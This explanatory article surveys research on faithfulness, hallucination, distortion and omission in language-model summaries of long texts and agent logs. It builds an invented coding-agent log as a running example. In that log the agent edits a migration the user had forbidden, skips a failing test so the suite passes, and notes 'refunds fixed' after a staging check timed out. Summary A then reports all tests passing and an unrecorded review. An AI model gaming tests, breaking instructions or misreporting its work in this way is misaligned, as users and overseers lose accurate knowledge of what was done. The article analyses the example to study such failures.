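# Faithfulness and omission errors in language-model summaries of long logs and documents

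## What counts as an error in a summary

Summarizing a text means shortening it while keeping its main information. Programs have done this for decades, and for most of that time they were *extractive*, meaning they copied passages from the original. Early extractive programs computed metrics on words and sentences to find the most relevant parts, according to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026). *Abstractive* summarizers write new sentences. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally summarize this way, and people use them to summarize meetings, doctors' conversations with patients and whole books.

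Unlike a program that writes its own sentences, one that only copies from the source cannot invent a name or a figure, but its summaries can still mislead. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had annotators examine 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made of 100 news articles. The annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. One article opens by saying that most climbers who attempt Everest fail to reach the top. It then says that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect waste there. One system kept the opening and the plan but left out the trash problem, so the failed climbs seem to be the reason for the clean-up. Another 4.9% of the summaries had no broken link of this kind but misled readers solely through what the system had selected.

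### Agent logs and a worked example

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the agent's log, also called a transcript, trace or trajectory, as the complete record of an attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines it similarly. A log holds roughly four kinds of entry: the user's instruction, the tool calls, the tool results, and the agent's own commentary. These deserve different amounts of trust because a test result comes from the program that ran the tests, whereas the commentary is a model's prose about its own work. Anthropic describes a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", although the only thing that matters is whether the database contains a reservation.

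An agent's log grows with each message, tool call and result. These accumulate in the model's *context window*, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response. The window is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic's larger models take up to a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000. When an agent's history outgrows the window, a common remedy is *compaction*, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier history. The user tends to read the *work report*, the account an agent gives of its work when it stops. So both the agent and the user can end up relying on a summary of the log.

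An invented log, short enough to check by eye, illustrates the possible errors. A user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a shop's refund code without editing the database migrations, which are scripts that change the structure of a live database. The log then runs as follows.

1. The agent runs the test suite: 40 tests pass and 3 fail.
2. It edits a migration.
3. It restores the migration to its original state.
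4. It edits the refund module.
5. It marks one of the failing tests as skipped, so that the test program will pass over it.
6. It runs the suite again: 42 tests pass and 1 is skipped.
7. It starts a check on staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, and the check times out.
8. It writes the note "refunds fixed".

Two of the three failing tests therefore pass by the end. The third might pass or fail, since the agent switched it off, and nothing in the log establishes that refunds work on staging. Now take two summaries:

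> Summary A: The agent edited the refund module. All 43 tests pass. The payments team reviewed the change.

> Summary B: The agent edited the refund module, and 42 tests passed.

### Faithfulness and truth

A summary makes *claims*, statements that someone can check one at a time. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which its source (the document, transcript or log that it condenses) supports those claims. Whether they are true is a separate property, which the research literature mostly calls *factuality*. A claim can be true but unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has the example of a source that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and a model that correctly answers 1998. Similarly, if the payments team did review the refund change but the log doesn't record it, Summary A's last sentence would be true but unfaithful to the log. A model can also be faithful to a misleading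 source and wrong about the world, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

A *commission error*, usually called a "hallucination", is any claim in a summary that the source does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source do not count. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard division of these errors into two types. An *intrinsic* error misrepresents material from the source, and an *extrinsic* error adds material from outside it.

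Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but the system combined them wrongly, so the error is intrinsic. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel does not appear in the article, so that error is extrinsic. Summary A has one error of each kind. "All 43 tests pass" is intrinsic because it misstates test counts given in the log, and the review by the payments team is extrinsic because the log does not mention one.

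Maynez and colleagues then measured how often this happened. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four one-sentence summaries from neural systems of the time and one by the BBC's journalist. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three agreed on at least one word. Depending on the system, 73.1% to 79.3% of summaries were hallucinated. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63.3% to 71.5% of each system's summaries and intrinsic errors in 16.9% to 19.9%.

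The journalists' summaries also failed, at a rate of 76.9%, almost entirely because of extrinsic additions. The "summary" in this collection is the sentence that introduces the article, and the journalist who writes it knows more than the article contains. Systems trained on these pairs learned to add detail. The journalists' details were presumably true (the researchers did not check them), but over 90% of the systems' extrinsic additions were erroneous.

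Those percentages are outdated, and they describe an unusually severe task for models far weaker than today's. The proportions seem to have changed as well. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that, in a hand-labelled sample of 100 unsupported statements from summaries, 83% of the more capable models' errors were intrinsic and 17% were extrinsic. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers of modern summaries should worry more about misreported details, such as a wrong test count, than about invented ones, such as a review by the payments team.

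Under the strict convention for judging a whole summary, one unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful, so A is unfaithful and B is faithful. Human annotators apparently do not follow this convention. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five LLM judges (language models with a prompt to grade text) rate every sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful overall. The human labels tracked the average sentence rating more closely than the worst one for all five judges in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two. In one collection, 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five judges rejected. An annotator reviewed 28 such sentences and agreed that 22 were unfaithful. When a study reports that people found a summary faithful, it is therefore often safer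 to assume that they found it mostly faithful.

### Distortion and omission

A *distortion* is an intrinsic error that gets the facts nearly right but changes the strength, scope or certainty of something in the source. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of hallucination in its instructions to an LLM judge for summaries of financial texts. At least two of them are distortions, namely over-generalization and dropping a hedge so that a tentative claim becomes definite. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who found that language models summarizing science often leave out details that limit a study's scope and overgeneralize its conclusions. In a summary of the refund log, "the staging check failed" would be a distortion, because it reports a definite failure when the check timed out without a result.

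An *omission* is information in the source that the reader needed and the summary does not convey. Distortions often begin with a deletion too, so a workable test for telling the two apart is whether the remaining text still follows from the source. If a summary shortens "the fix probably works" to "the fix works", it makes a claim that the source does not support, which is a commission error. Leaving out a whole sentence about a skipped test is an omission if the reader needed to know about it, even though the remaining text may be accurate.

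The log supports both claims in Summary B, but B omits the skipped test, the staging time-out and the edit to a migration that the user had put off limits. Summary A omits them too, and also makes two commission errors. A reader of B will probably assume that the suite has 42 tests, that all of them pass and that the job is done. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that such errors are hard to catch because a summary can have full factual support while lacking a decision, qualification, quantity or condition, and the missing fact leaves no words in the output for a checker to inspect.

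News headlines and previews can mislead in the same way. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that missing background was the main reason accurate previews led readers to wrong conclusions, and that restoring the background or condition often prevented them. B would need only a few more words: "one failing test skipped, staging check timed out, a migration edited and restored".

The definition includes the word "needed" because every summary leaves out most of its source, so absence alone cannot be an error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) examined 192 summaries of short conversations between people and AI assistants. When any missing detail counted as an error, 73.4% of the summaries were at fault, compared with 29.7% when a summary only had to acknowledge each turn of the conversation. Ramnath and colleagues concede that which details are necessary depends entirely on the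 user. For example, the migration edit has no net effect on the code, so a colleague who only wants to know whether to release the fix could do without hearing about it. The user who forbade such edits presumably wants to know that the agent made one, so B has three omissions for that user and two for the colleague.

### Where the labels blur

Commission errors also lack a sharp definition, even though there is at least a sentence to examine. One difficulty is added content that happens to be true. The BBC article on the mayoral race never mentions 2016, but the journalist and one of the systems both correctly supplied the year. This is an extrinsic error under Maynez and colleagues' definition, but they argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and agree with background knowledge. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues,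 2022) reports that most researchers are more cautious, because a reader cannot verify the addition from the source. The cautious position seems right for agent logs, because the log is usually the only place where a user could look up what an agent did, whereas an encyclopedia can confirm the year of an election.

The definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors have also changed. Ji and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. The older definition of intrinsic is wider and also covers misrepresentation. If a source says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic under both definitions. They differ on "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article does not establish whether Khan had held the office, so the phrase misrepresents the source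 without contradicting it. That makes it intrinsic under the older definition, but it looks extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. *HalluLens* (2025) instead defines extrinsic errors in relation to a model's training data. A percentage of "extrinsic hallucinations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. The older definition of intrinsic is more useful for logs, where many errors are wrong combinations of real events.

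A different problem is deciding how much a summary may infer beyond the wording of its source. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to define this limit in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They write *D* for the document, *E* for knowledge of the outside world, *s* for a sentence of the summary, ⊨ for "logically implies" and ¬ for "not". The classes below are theirs, and all but one of the examples apply them to the refund log.

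| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* has an equivalent for each event, relation or state in *s* | "The agent edited the refund module." |
| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, without such an equivalent for everything in *s* | "Two of the tests that failed at first now pass." |
| Out-dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *E* ∪ *D* ⊨ *s* | "Nicklaus won the Masters six times", from an article that mentions only his six green jackets |
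| Fabricated | *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s*, and *E* ∪ *D* ⊭ *s* | "The payments team reviewed the change." |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | "All 43 tests pass." |

The green jacket is the prize for winning the Masters golf tournament. A golf fan would call the sentence about Nicklaus faithful, and someone who has never watched golf would not. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences and put about 9% in this out-dependent class, against roughly 15% that were plainly unfaithful. A stricter rule on outside knowledge would thus raise the error rate from 15% to 24% without changing a word of any summary. (They have a further label, "ambiguous", for sentences with two readings that fall into different classes, but it covered fewer than 1%.)

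Inferences of this sort are common in summaries of agent logs. The log records only that two tests passed after the edit to the refund module. Most programmers would still accept the sentence "The edit to the refund module repaired two tests", since the agent had restored the migration and no other change to the code remained, but tests sometimes fail and then pass for reasons unrelated to the code.

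The hardest case is a source that contains a falsehood. Suppose the skipped test was the one that exposed the customer's bug, and the bug is still there. The note "refunds fixed" is then false, but a line of the log supports a summary that says "the refund bug is fixed". The scheme in the table doesn't cover this case, because Ding and colleagues assume that the document and the outside world never contradict each other. Ramnath and colleagues have a more suitable category, *viewpoint distortion*, for summaries that present something a speaker said as an established fact. They found it in 20.8% of their summaries. In one of their examples, an assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary states that the assistant began looking one up, which the summarizer had no way of knowing. They consider this tolerable when little is at stake but a problem when a lot is, as in a bank's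 conversations with its clients.

Suppose a log contains an agent's remark that it fixed a bug in code that pays out refunds, along with a skipped test and a time-out. On one view, the summary "the refund bug is fixed" is a distortion because it presents the agent's remark as if a test had confirmed it. "The agent noted that refunds were fixed" is faithful, but it can still leave the user with a false belief if the summary omits the skipped test and the time-out.

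## Fabricated and distorted content in summaries of long texts

A language model writes a summary one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and picks one, usually a likely one. Let *x* be the source together with the user's instructions, let *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on be the tokens of the summary, and let θ be the numbers that training has set inside the model. The probability of the whole summary is then a product with one factor per token:

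*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*θ(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*θ(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *P*θ(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

A token can be likely because *x* supports it, because similar texts in the training data contained it (the influence of θ), or because it continues the previous sentence well (the earlier *y*s). The formula doesn't distinguish between these reasons, which is roughly why a commission error reads as fluently as the rest of a summary.

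### How unsupported claims arise

A model can fill gaps in the source with details that are common in its training data. Many descriptions of software changes mention a review, for example, so a model trained on them is more likely to invent one, such as the payments team's review in Summary A.

Models can also assume what is usual even when the source provides the answer. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three models multiple-choice questions about texts that give familiar words a special meaning, as contracts and technical manuals do. Without the definition, the models often repeated the same wrong answer, so neither their consistency nor their stated confidence reliably revealed errors. Adding the definition fixed most errors on synthetic questions but only about half of those on real contracts. The contract result is more worrying for summaries, because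 the source normally contains the definition. If a shop's manual defines a "refund" as store credit, a summary may still report that customers got their money back.

Summaries can also introduce errors by wrongly combining details from different parts of a text. "All 43 tests pass" in Summary A probably arose this way. The total of 43 comes from step 1, where 40 tests passed and 3 failed, and the passing result comes from step 6, where 42 passed. Long logs offer more chances for such errors. A log with *n* test runs contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of runs that a summary could confuse, which is one pair in the refund log and 1,225 in a log with fifty runs.

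Models can learn to add unsupported content from the summaries they are trained on, as the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested did from BBC introductions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists three observations behind the belief that language models have largely solved summarization, and one of them is that model summaries contain fewer hallucinations than human references. Because human references can contain unsupported content too, a model can hallucinate less than they do and still add a good deal. Training summaries are probably a smaller cause of this problem in today's chatbots than in the systems of 2020, since developers also train chatbots on ratings of their answers.

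Finally, what a model writes next depends on what it has already written, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by planting errors in the record of a model's earlier turns in a long task. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the number of planted errors rose. The effect persisted in larger models, at least among those that answer without reasoning first. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates the same kind of influence in a much smaller setting, measuring how far a "Yes" or "No" placed in the model's previous turn shifts the odds for its answer to a different question. Neither experiment involved summaries, but the mechanism should carry over. For example, after a summary has stated that all 43 tests pass, "the fix is ready for release" is a more natural next sentence than "one test is skipped".

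### Errors near the end of a summary

If a model's earlier sentences can cause errors in later ones, the end of a long summary should be less faithful than the beginning, because more of the model's own text precedes it. Experiments on long-document summaries have found this pattern in some models. In one set of tests, researchers had small open models summarize Wikipedia text, split each summary into five consecutive parts and scored the faithfulness of each part from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B, writing long summaries of 7,000-token inputs, scored 0.74, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.73 on the first four parts and 0.64 on the last, a drop of 10.3 points from the average of the first four. The effect was stronger in longer summaries.

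Researchers examined whether attention or decoding causes summaries to get worse near the end. Attention determines how much weight each earlier token gets when the model produces the next one, and decoding is the procedure for picking tokens. One comparison suggests that attention plays a part. Qwen2.5 7B can run with a "sliding window", which limits each token to attending to nearby text. Standard-length summaries got worse at the end for three of the eight input lengths tested with the window on, and for six with it off, so the decline didn't occur at every length in either setting. It isn't obvious why a window would help, since one might expect it to cut the end of a summary off from the source.

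The same researchers tried four remedies on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Average of parts 1–4 | Part 5 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarize chunks of the source separately, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| A version of the model with extra training on long outputs | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some of the earlier text | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
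| Context-aware decoding, which favours tokens that depend on the source | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Summarizing in chunks worked best, presumably because each partial summary is short and ends before faithfulness starts to decline. Context-aware decoding made the first four parts more faithful and did not change the faithfulness of the ending, although it looks harmful if one reads only the last column.

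### How a study arrived at 75%

One often-cited figure for unsupported content is much higher than those above. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) reported in *From Single to Multi* that, on average, up to 75% of the content in a model's summaries was hallucinated. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. These models are now old, but their age explains only part of the figure, and most of the rest comes from the counting method.

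The researchers started from two collections of artificial documents, one of news articles and one of conversations, averaging about 750 words each. Whoever built the collections had written every document around a known list of "insights", meaning units of information, and had sorted these by subtopic. Belem and colleagues gave each model between 2 and 10 documents and asked for a bullet-point summary of what they contained on one subtopic. GPT-4o mini then compared each bullet with the known insights on that subtopic. The hallucination rate of a summary was

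(bullets that match no known insight on the subtopic) ÷ (all bullets in the summary),

averaged over all summaries. Depending on the model and the number of documents, the rate was between about 20% and 45% for news and between 52% and 75% for conversations.

A bullet can fail this test without stating anything false. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the tests in the refund log, and one bullet reads "The agent edited the refund module". The log supports the bullet, but it is off the subject, so it would count as a hallucination. The same goes for a bullet that repeats an earlier one, or that merely announces that the log concerns testing. The judge also compared insights one to one, so a bullet that correctly merged two of them could fail. Scoring rules mattered a great deal for the conversations, where the decision whether to accept a partial match changed the results by about 30%. (Belem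 and colleagues chose to accept partial matches, the more lenient option.)

They then inspected more than 700 bullets by hand from summaries of two documents and sorted the errors into overlapping categories. In the news summaries, most errors were bullets that were uninformative or ignored the instructions. Depending on the model, 9% to 37% of errors misrepresented a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim, and 0% to 9% were fabrications. For GPT-4o, in the basic version of the task, 22% of errors misrepresented a detail and none were fabrications. If as many as 45% of its bullets counted as errors, about 10% of its bullets would have misrepresented the source. This rough estimate is closer than 75% to what most people mean by an unfaithful summary.

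The study also found that later bullets were less accurate than earlier ones, which fits the decline described above. This is again partly a result of how errors were counted. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with one or two "takeaway" bullets, and a takeaway that adds no information counts as an error. The trend was reversed at the very start of the summaries because models often opened with a broad remark.

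In a separate test, the researchers asked models about subtopics that were related to the documents but absent from them, and told them to answer "No insights found" if a subtopic was missing. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79.35%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining in about 71% of cases. Models wrote more of these summaries as the number of documents grew. These unwarranted summaries are harder to dismiss than the 75% figure, because even if every bullet were true of the documents, a reader who asked what the log records about a security review and received five bullets would conclude that a review had taken place.

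### Overgeneralized findings

Misrepresented details were more common than fabrications in those summaries, and the same seems to hold for summaries of science. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, a 2025 article in the journal Royal Society Open Science, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they condensed. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

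- It turns a finding about a specific group or quantity into a *generic*, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

According to the conclusion of one abstract, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim of safety that was not in the conclusion.

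The headline rates are the percentage of summaries that contain a broad conclusion minus the percentage of originals that do. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of the three kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries, which gives a rate of 45%. Across three different prompts, the rate was 45–60% for ChatGPT-4o, 69–73% for Llama 3.3 70B and 26–67% for DeepSeek. Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%, and their summaries did not differ statistically significantly from the originals. The newer models mostly did worse than the older ones.

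For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. These were not broader than the articles to a statistically significant degree. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Their abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* as five times more likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, 4.85 times the odds would mean 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many, though still a large gap. The experts were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have compared less well with the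 models.

The definition of an error is strict as well. In one of the researchers' examples, the abstract states that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers, and the summary changes this to "is associated with". Peters and Chin-Yee argue that the past tense limits a claim to the people in the study and that authors may have chosen it for that reason. They may be right, but few readers would act differently because of the tense, whereas a doctor might well do so after reading that dulaglutide is safe. The error rates count both kinds of change together.

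Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of broad conclusions instead fell from 11% to 4%. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase to the way people who try not to think of an elephant end up thinking of one, though they say this explanation still needs testing.

They offer a more ordinary explanation for the general tendency. Developers train chatbots on human ratings, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident and apply widely. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another possible explanation. It found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, more highly than laypeople and experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not. A model with that preference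 would drop a phrase such as "among 200 adults in the trial" even though it limits the claim.

### Lost hedges

Scope is one thing a summary can inflate, and certainty is another. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, write *c* for the certainty that a text expresses and define the change in a rewritten text as

δ = *c*(rewritten text) − *c*(original text).

A positive δ means that the rewritten version sounds more certain. They measure distortion as the share of texts with a nonzero δ. Since *c* can't be measured directly from a sentence, they had GPT-5.4 mini compare each pair of texts twice, in both orders, and pick the one that expressed the main finding with more certainty. Agreement between human annotators was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the model's choices tracked the annotators' average better than a typical annotator's did.

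Five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When asked only to paraphrase, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiological ones. The highest figure, 75.3%, came from a Gemini 3.1 model asked to report findings in the style of the New York Times, a task where some change of tone is expected. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Since the inputs were single sentences, the problem does not depend on long inputs, but it can build up over repeated rewriting. A Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

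Errors in clinical summaries are more one-sided. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether models keep the uncertainty of a diagnosis when they summarize or revise clinical text. When they failed, they nearly always turned a hedged diagnosis into a definite one. Smaller shifts in certainty and excessive hedging together made up less than 8% of the cases in which the output kept the diagnosis. A prompt that guarded against the problem reduced it, but the models still stated 24% to 29% of hedged diagnoses as fact in their summaries.

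Summaries may be more likely to drop conversational hedges, such as "I sort of think", than formal ones, such as "the evidence suggests". In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, summarization removed mainly conversational hedges and left formal ones relatively more prominent.

Researchers disagree about whether lowering a model's *temperature* makes its summaries more faithful. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. In the experiments on certainty, always picking the most likely token consistently made distortion worse. The two studies used different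 models and measured different things, so both results could be right, but the evidence that temperature 0 produces faithful summaries is limited.

### Rates for recent models

Published error rates for recent models range from about 1% to over 90%, mainly because they count different things. A leaderboard by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, reports rates near the low end. Vectara has each model summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and instructs it to use only the article and infer nothing. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated. The rate is the share of summaries counted as hallucinated, so it doesn't show how many claims in a summary were wrong or how badly. It excludes articles that a model declines to summarize.

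When Vectara launched the current version of its hallucination leaderboard in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Several stronger models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. One possible reason is that reasoning models draw more inferences, which the instructions forbid. Rates were generally higher for longer articles and for technical ones. Small differences between models mean little because the detector also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's researchers, acknowledges the limits of existing detectors and proposes an LLM judge that uses human-labelled examples.

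Some of the clearest figures for inputs longer than 32,000 tokens come from questions about documents, not from summaries. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measures how often models invent answers. The lowest rate was 1.19%, by the open model GLM 4.5. With 128,000 tokens of input, the lowest rate was 3.19%, and only 5 of 26 models stayed below 10%. With 200,000 tokens, none did. The study also found that the ability to locate information in a document was only weakly related to resistance to fabrication, so a model that is good at finding the right passage may still invent an answer when the document doesn't contain one. Higher temperatures reduced fabrication for most models, which is one more reason to doubt the advice to set the temperature to 0.

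The highest rates come from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which counts overstatement in reports that newer AI systems wrote after searching the web and reading many sources. The paper calls a claim *smoothed* if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support it, but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. In one example, a report concluded that one way of building image generators looked more promising than another, called diffusion. A paper the report cited found that its own model beat a diffusion model in human ratings, but a table in the same paper showed that it lost on an automatic test.

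Their method first extracts the main conclusions of a report. For each conclusion, one model searches the cited documents for support and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it. A judge model receives both sets of evidence, sorted by subject, and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading, including pure fabrication). Smoothing is considered material at a score of 3 or more. The table gives the lowest and highest share of conclusions for each system across four sets of research questions.

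| System | Score 3 or more | Score 4 or 5 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 0–0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 0–1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% | 0–1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 0–0.9% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% | 7–13% | 0.2–3.0% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% | 1.5–7.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% | 0–1.8% |

Commercial systems now rarely fabricate conclusions outright (under 2%), but in nearly every test a quarter or more of their conclusions are materially stronger than the evidence. These percentages cover only statements in which a report takes a position, not the plain facts it also contains, which are presumably more reliable. The table therefore does not show that half of what Claude Opus 5.5 writes is overstated. A checker that looks only for some support in a cited source would pass most smoothed claims,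 because by definition some of the evidence supports them.

It is less clear why the systems differ so much. The number of documents they condense is probably not the cause. Systems that cited more documents did smooth more, and Gemini Deep Research cited and smoothed the most, but within any one system, reports with more documents were hardly any worse (the correlation was 0.03). Singha Roy and colleagues also point to shallow reading, and they found that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing. But shallow reading can't account for the ranking either, because GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and was still one of the two systems that smoothed least.

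## What summaries of long texts leave out

A report can overstate its evidence simply by leaving out the part that points the other way, and every summary has to leave something out. A 1,000-token summary of a 100,000-token source has 1% of the source's length. It can still hold much more than 1% of the information, because long texts repeat themselves (logs especially) and a summary can condense fifty lines of test output into one. But length does limit *coverage*, the share of the source's important facts that a summary conveys. If the reader needs *n* facts and the summary has room for only *k* of them, then

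coverage ≤ *k* / *n*.

For example, a 1,000-token summary can hold 40 facts if each fact takes 25 tokens. A reader who needs 100 facts from the source will miss at least 60 of them, however good the model is.

Many omissions are unrelated to this limit. Summary B of the refund log had room for the few missing words, so the model that wrote it would have predicted the user's needs poorly.

### Length and selection

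An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note that the doctor will sign. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such products on recordings of eight acted consultations. Each product's notes were about the same length whether the consultation lasted 5 minutes or 11, which suggests that most of them aim for a set length. A longer consultation usually contains more that matters, so *n* grows while *k* stays the same.

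In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from 14 transcripts and compared the notes with lists of key facts. The notes included a smaller share of the facts correctly when the transcript was longer or the list had more entries, although both correlations were of borderline significance.

Very short notes leave out more. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compared five scribes on 14 simulated consultations. Notes from a free product averaged 271 words and left out 34% of the key facts. Notes from the other four averaged between 446 and 516 words and left out 13% to 19%. Among those four, however, the product with the shortest notes omitted the least. Draper and colleagues also found no significant link between a note's length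 and its number of errors. Above some minimum length, what a product includes seems to matter more than how much it writes.

That choice is hard partly because readers disagree about what they need. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 details that a detection tool had flagged as missing from 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them (56.4%) to be meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71 (28.4%), about half of the 141. A summary that satisfied one clinician would therefore have seemed incomplete or cluttered to the other.

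Models are also inconsistent in what they leave out. Kernberg and colleagues ran each transcript through ChatGPT-4 three times. On average, 53% of the key facts were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% were correct in only one or two. Anderson and colleagues tested five scribes, which all got the same 36% of facts right and all missed or garbled the same 4%. Each of the remaining facts, 60% of the total, was captured by some scribes but not others. Because nearly every fact was captured by at least one scribe, few can have been inherently difficult. A second summary of the same source would often recover something that the first left out.

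Some omissions come from the summary's format and recur every time. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined notes by three commercial scribes and found that one product repeatedly dropped the diagnosis the clinician had told the patient. One of its notes kept the advice for gastroenteritis without naming the condition. The researchers verified 53 findings of this kind, all from that product and spread across both of its note templates, so they attribute them to the way it lays out its notes.

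### The middle of the source

The position of a fact in the source can also affect what happens to it. Older language models used information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether the same is true of summaries. (This is a different matter from the decline towards the end of the summary itself.)

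They first needed an automatic way to score faithfulness, so they compared several on eight collections of long-document summaries that people had already labelled. They chose a checker called MiniCheck, which had a balanced accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did only slightly better, at 64.1%. A checker this inaccurate can't be trusted on a single summary, though its scores may still show a trend across hundreds.

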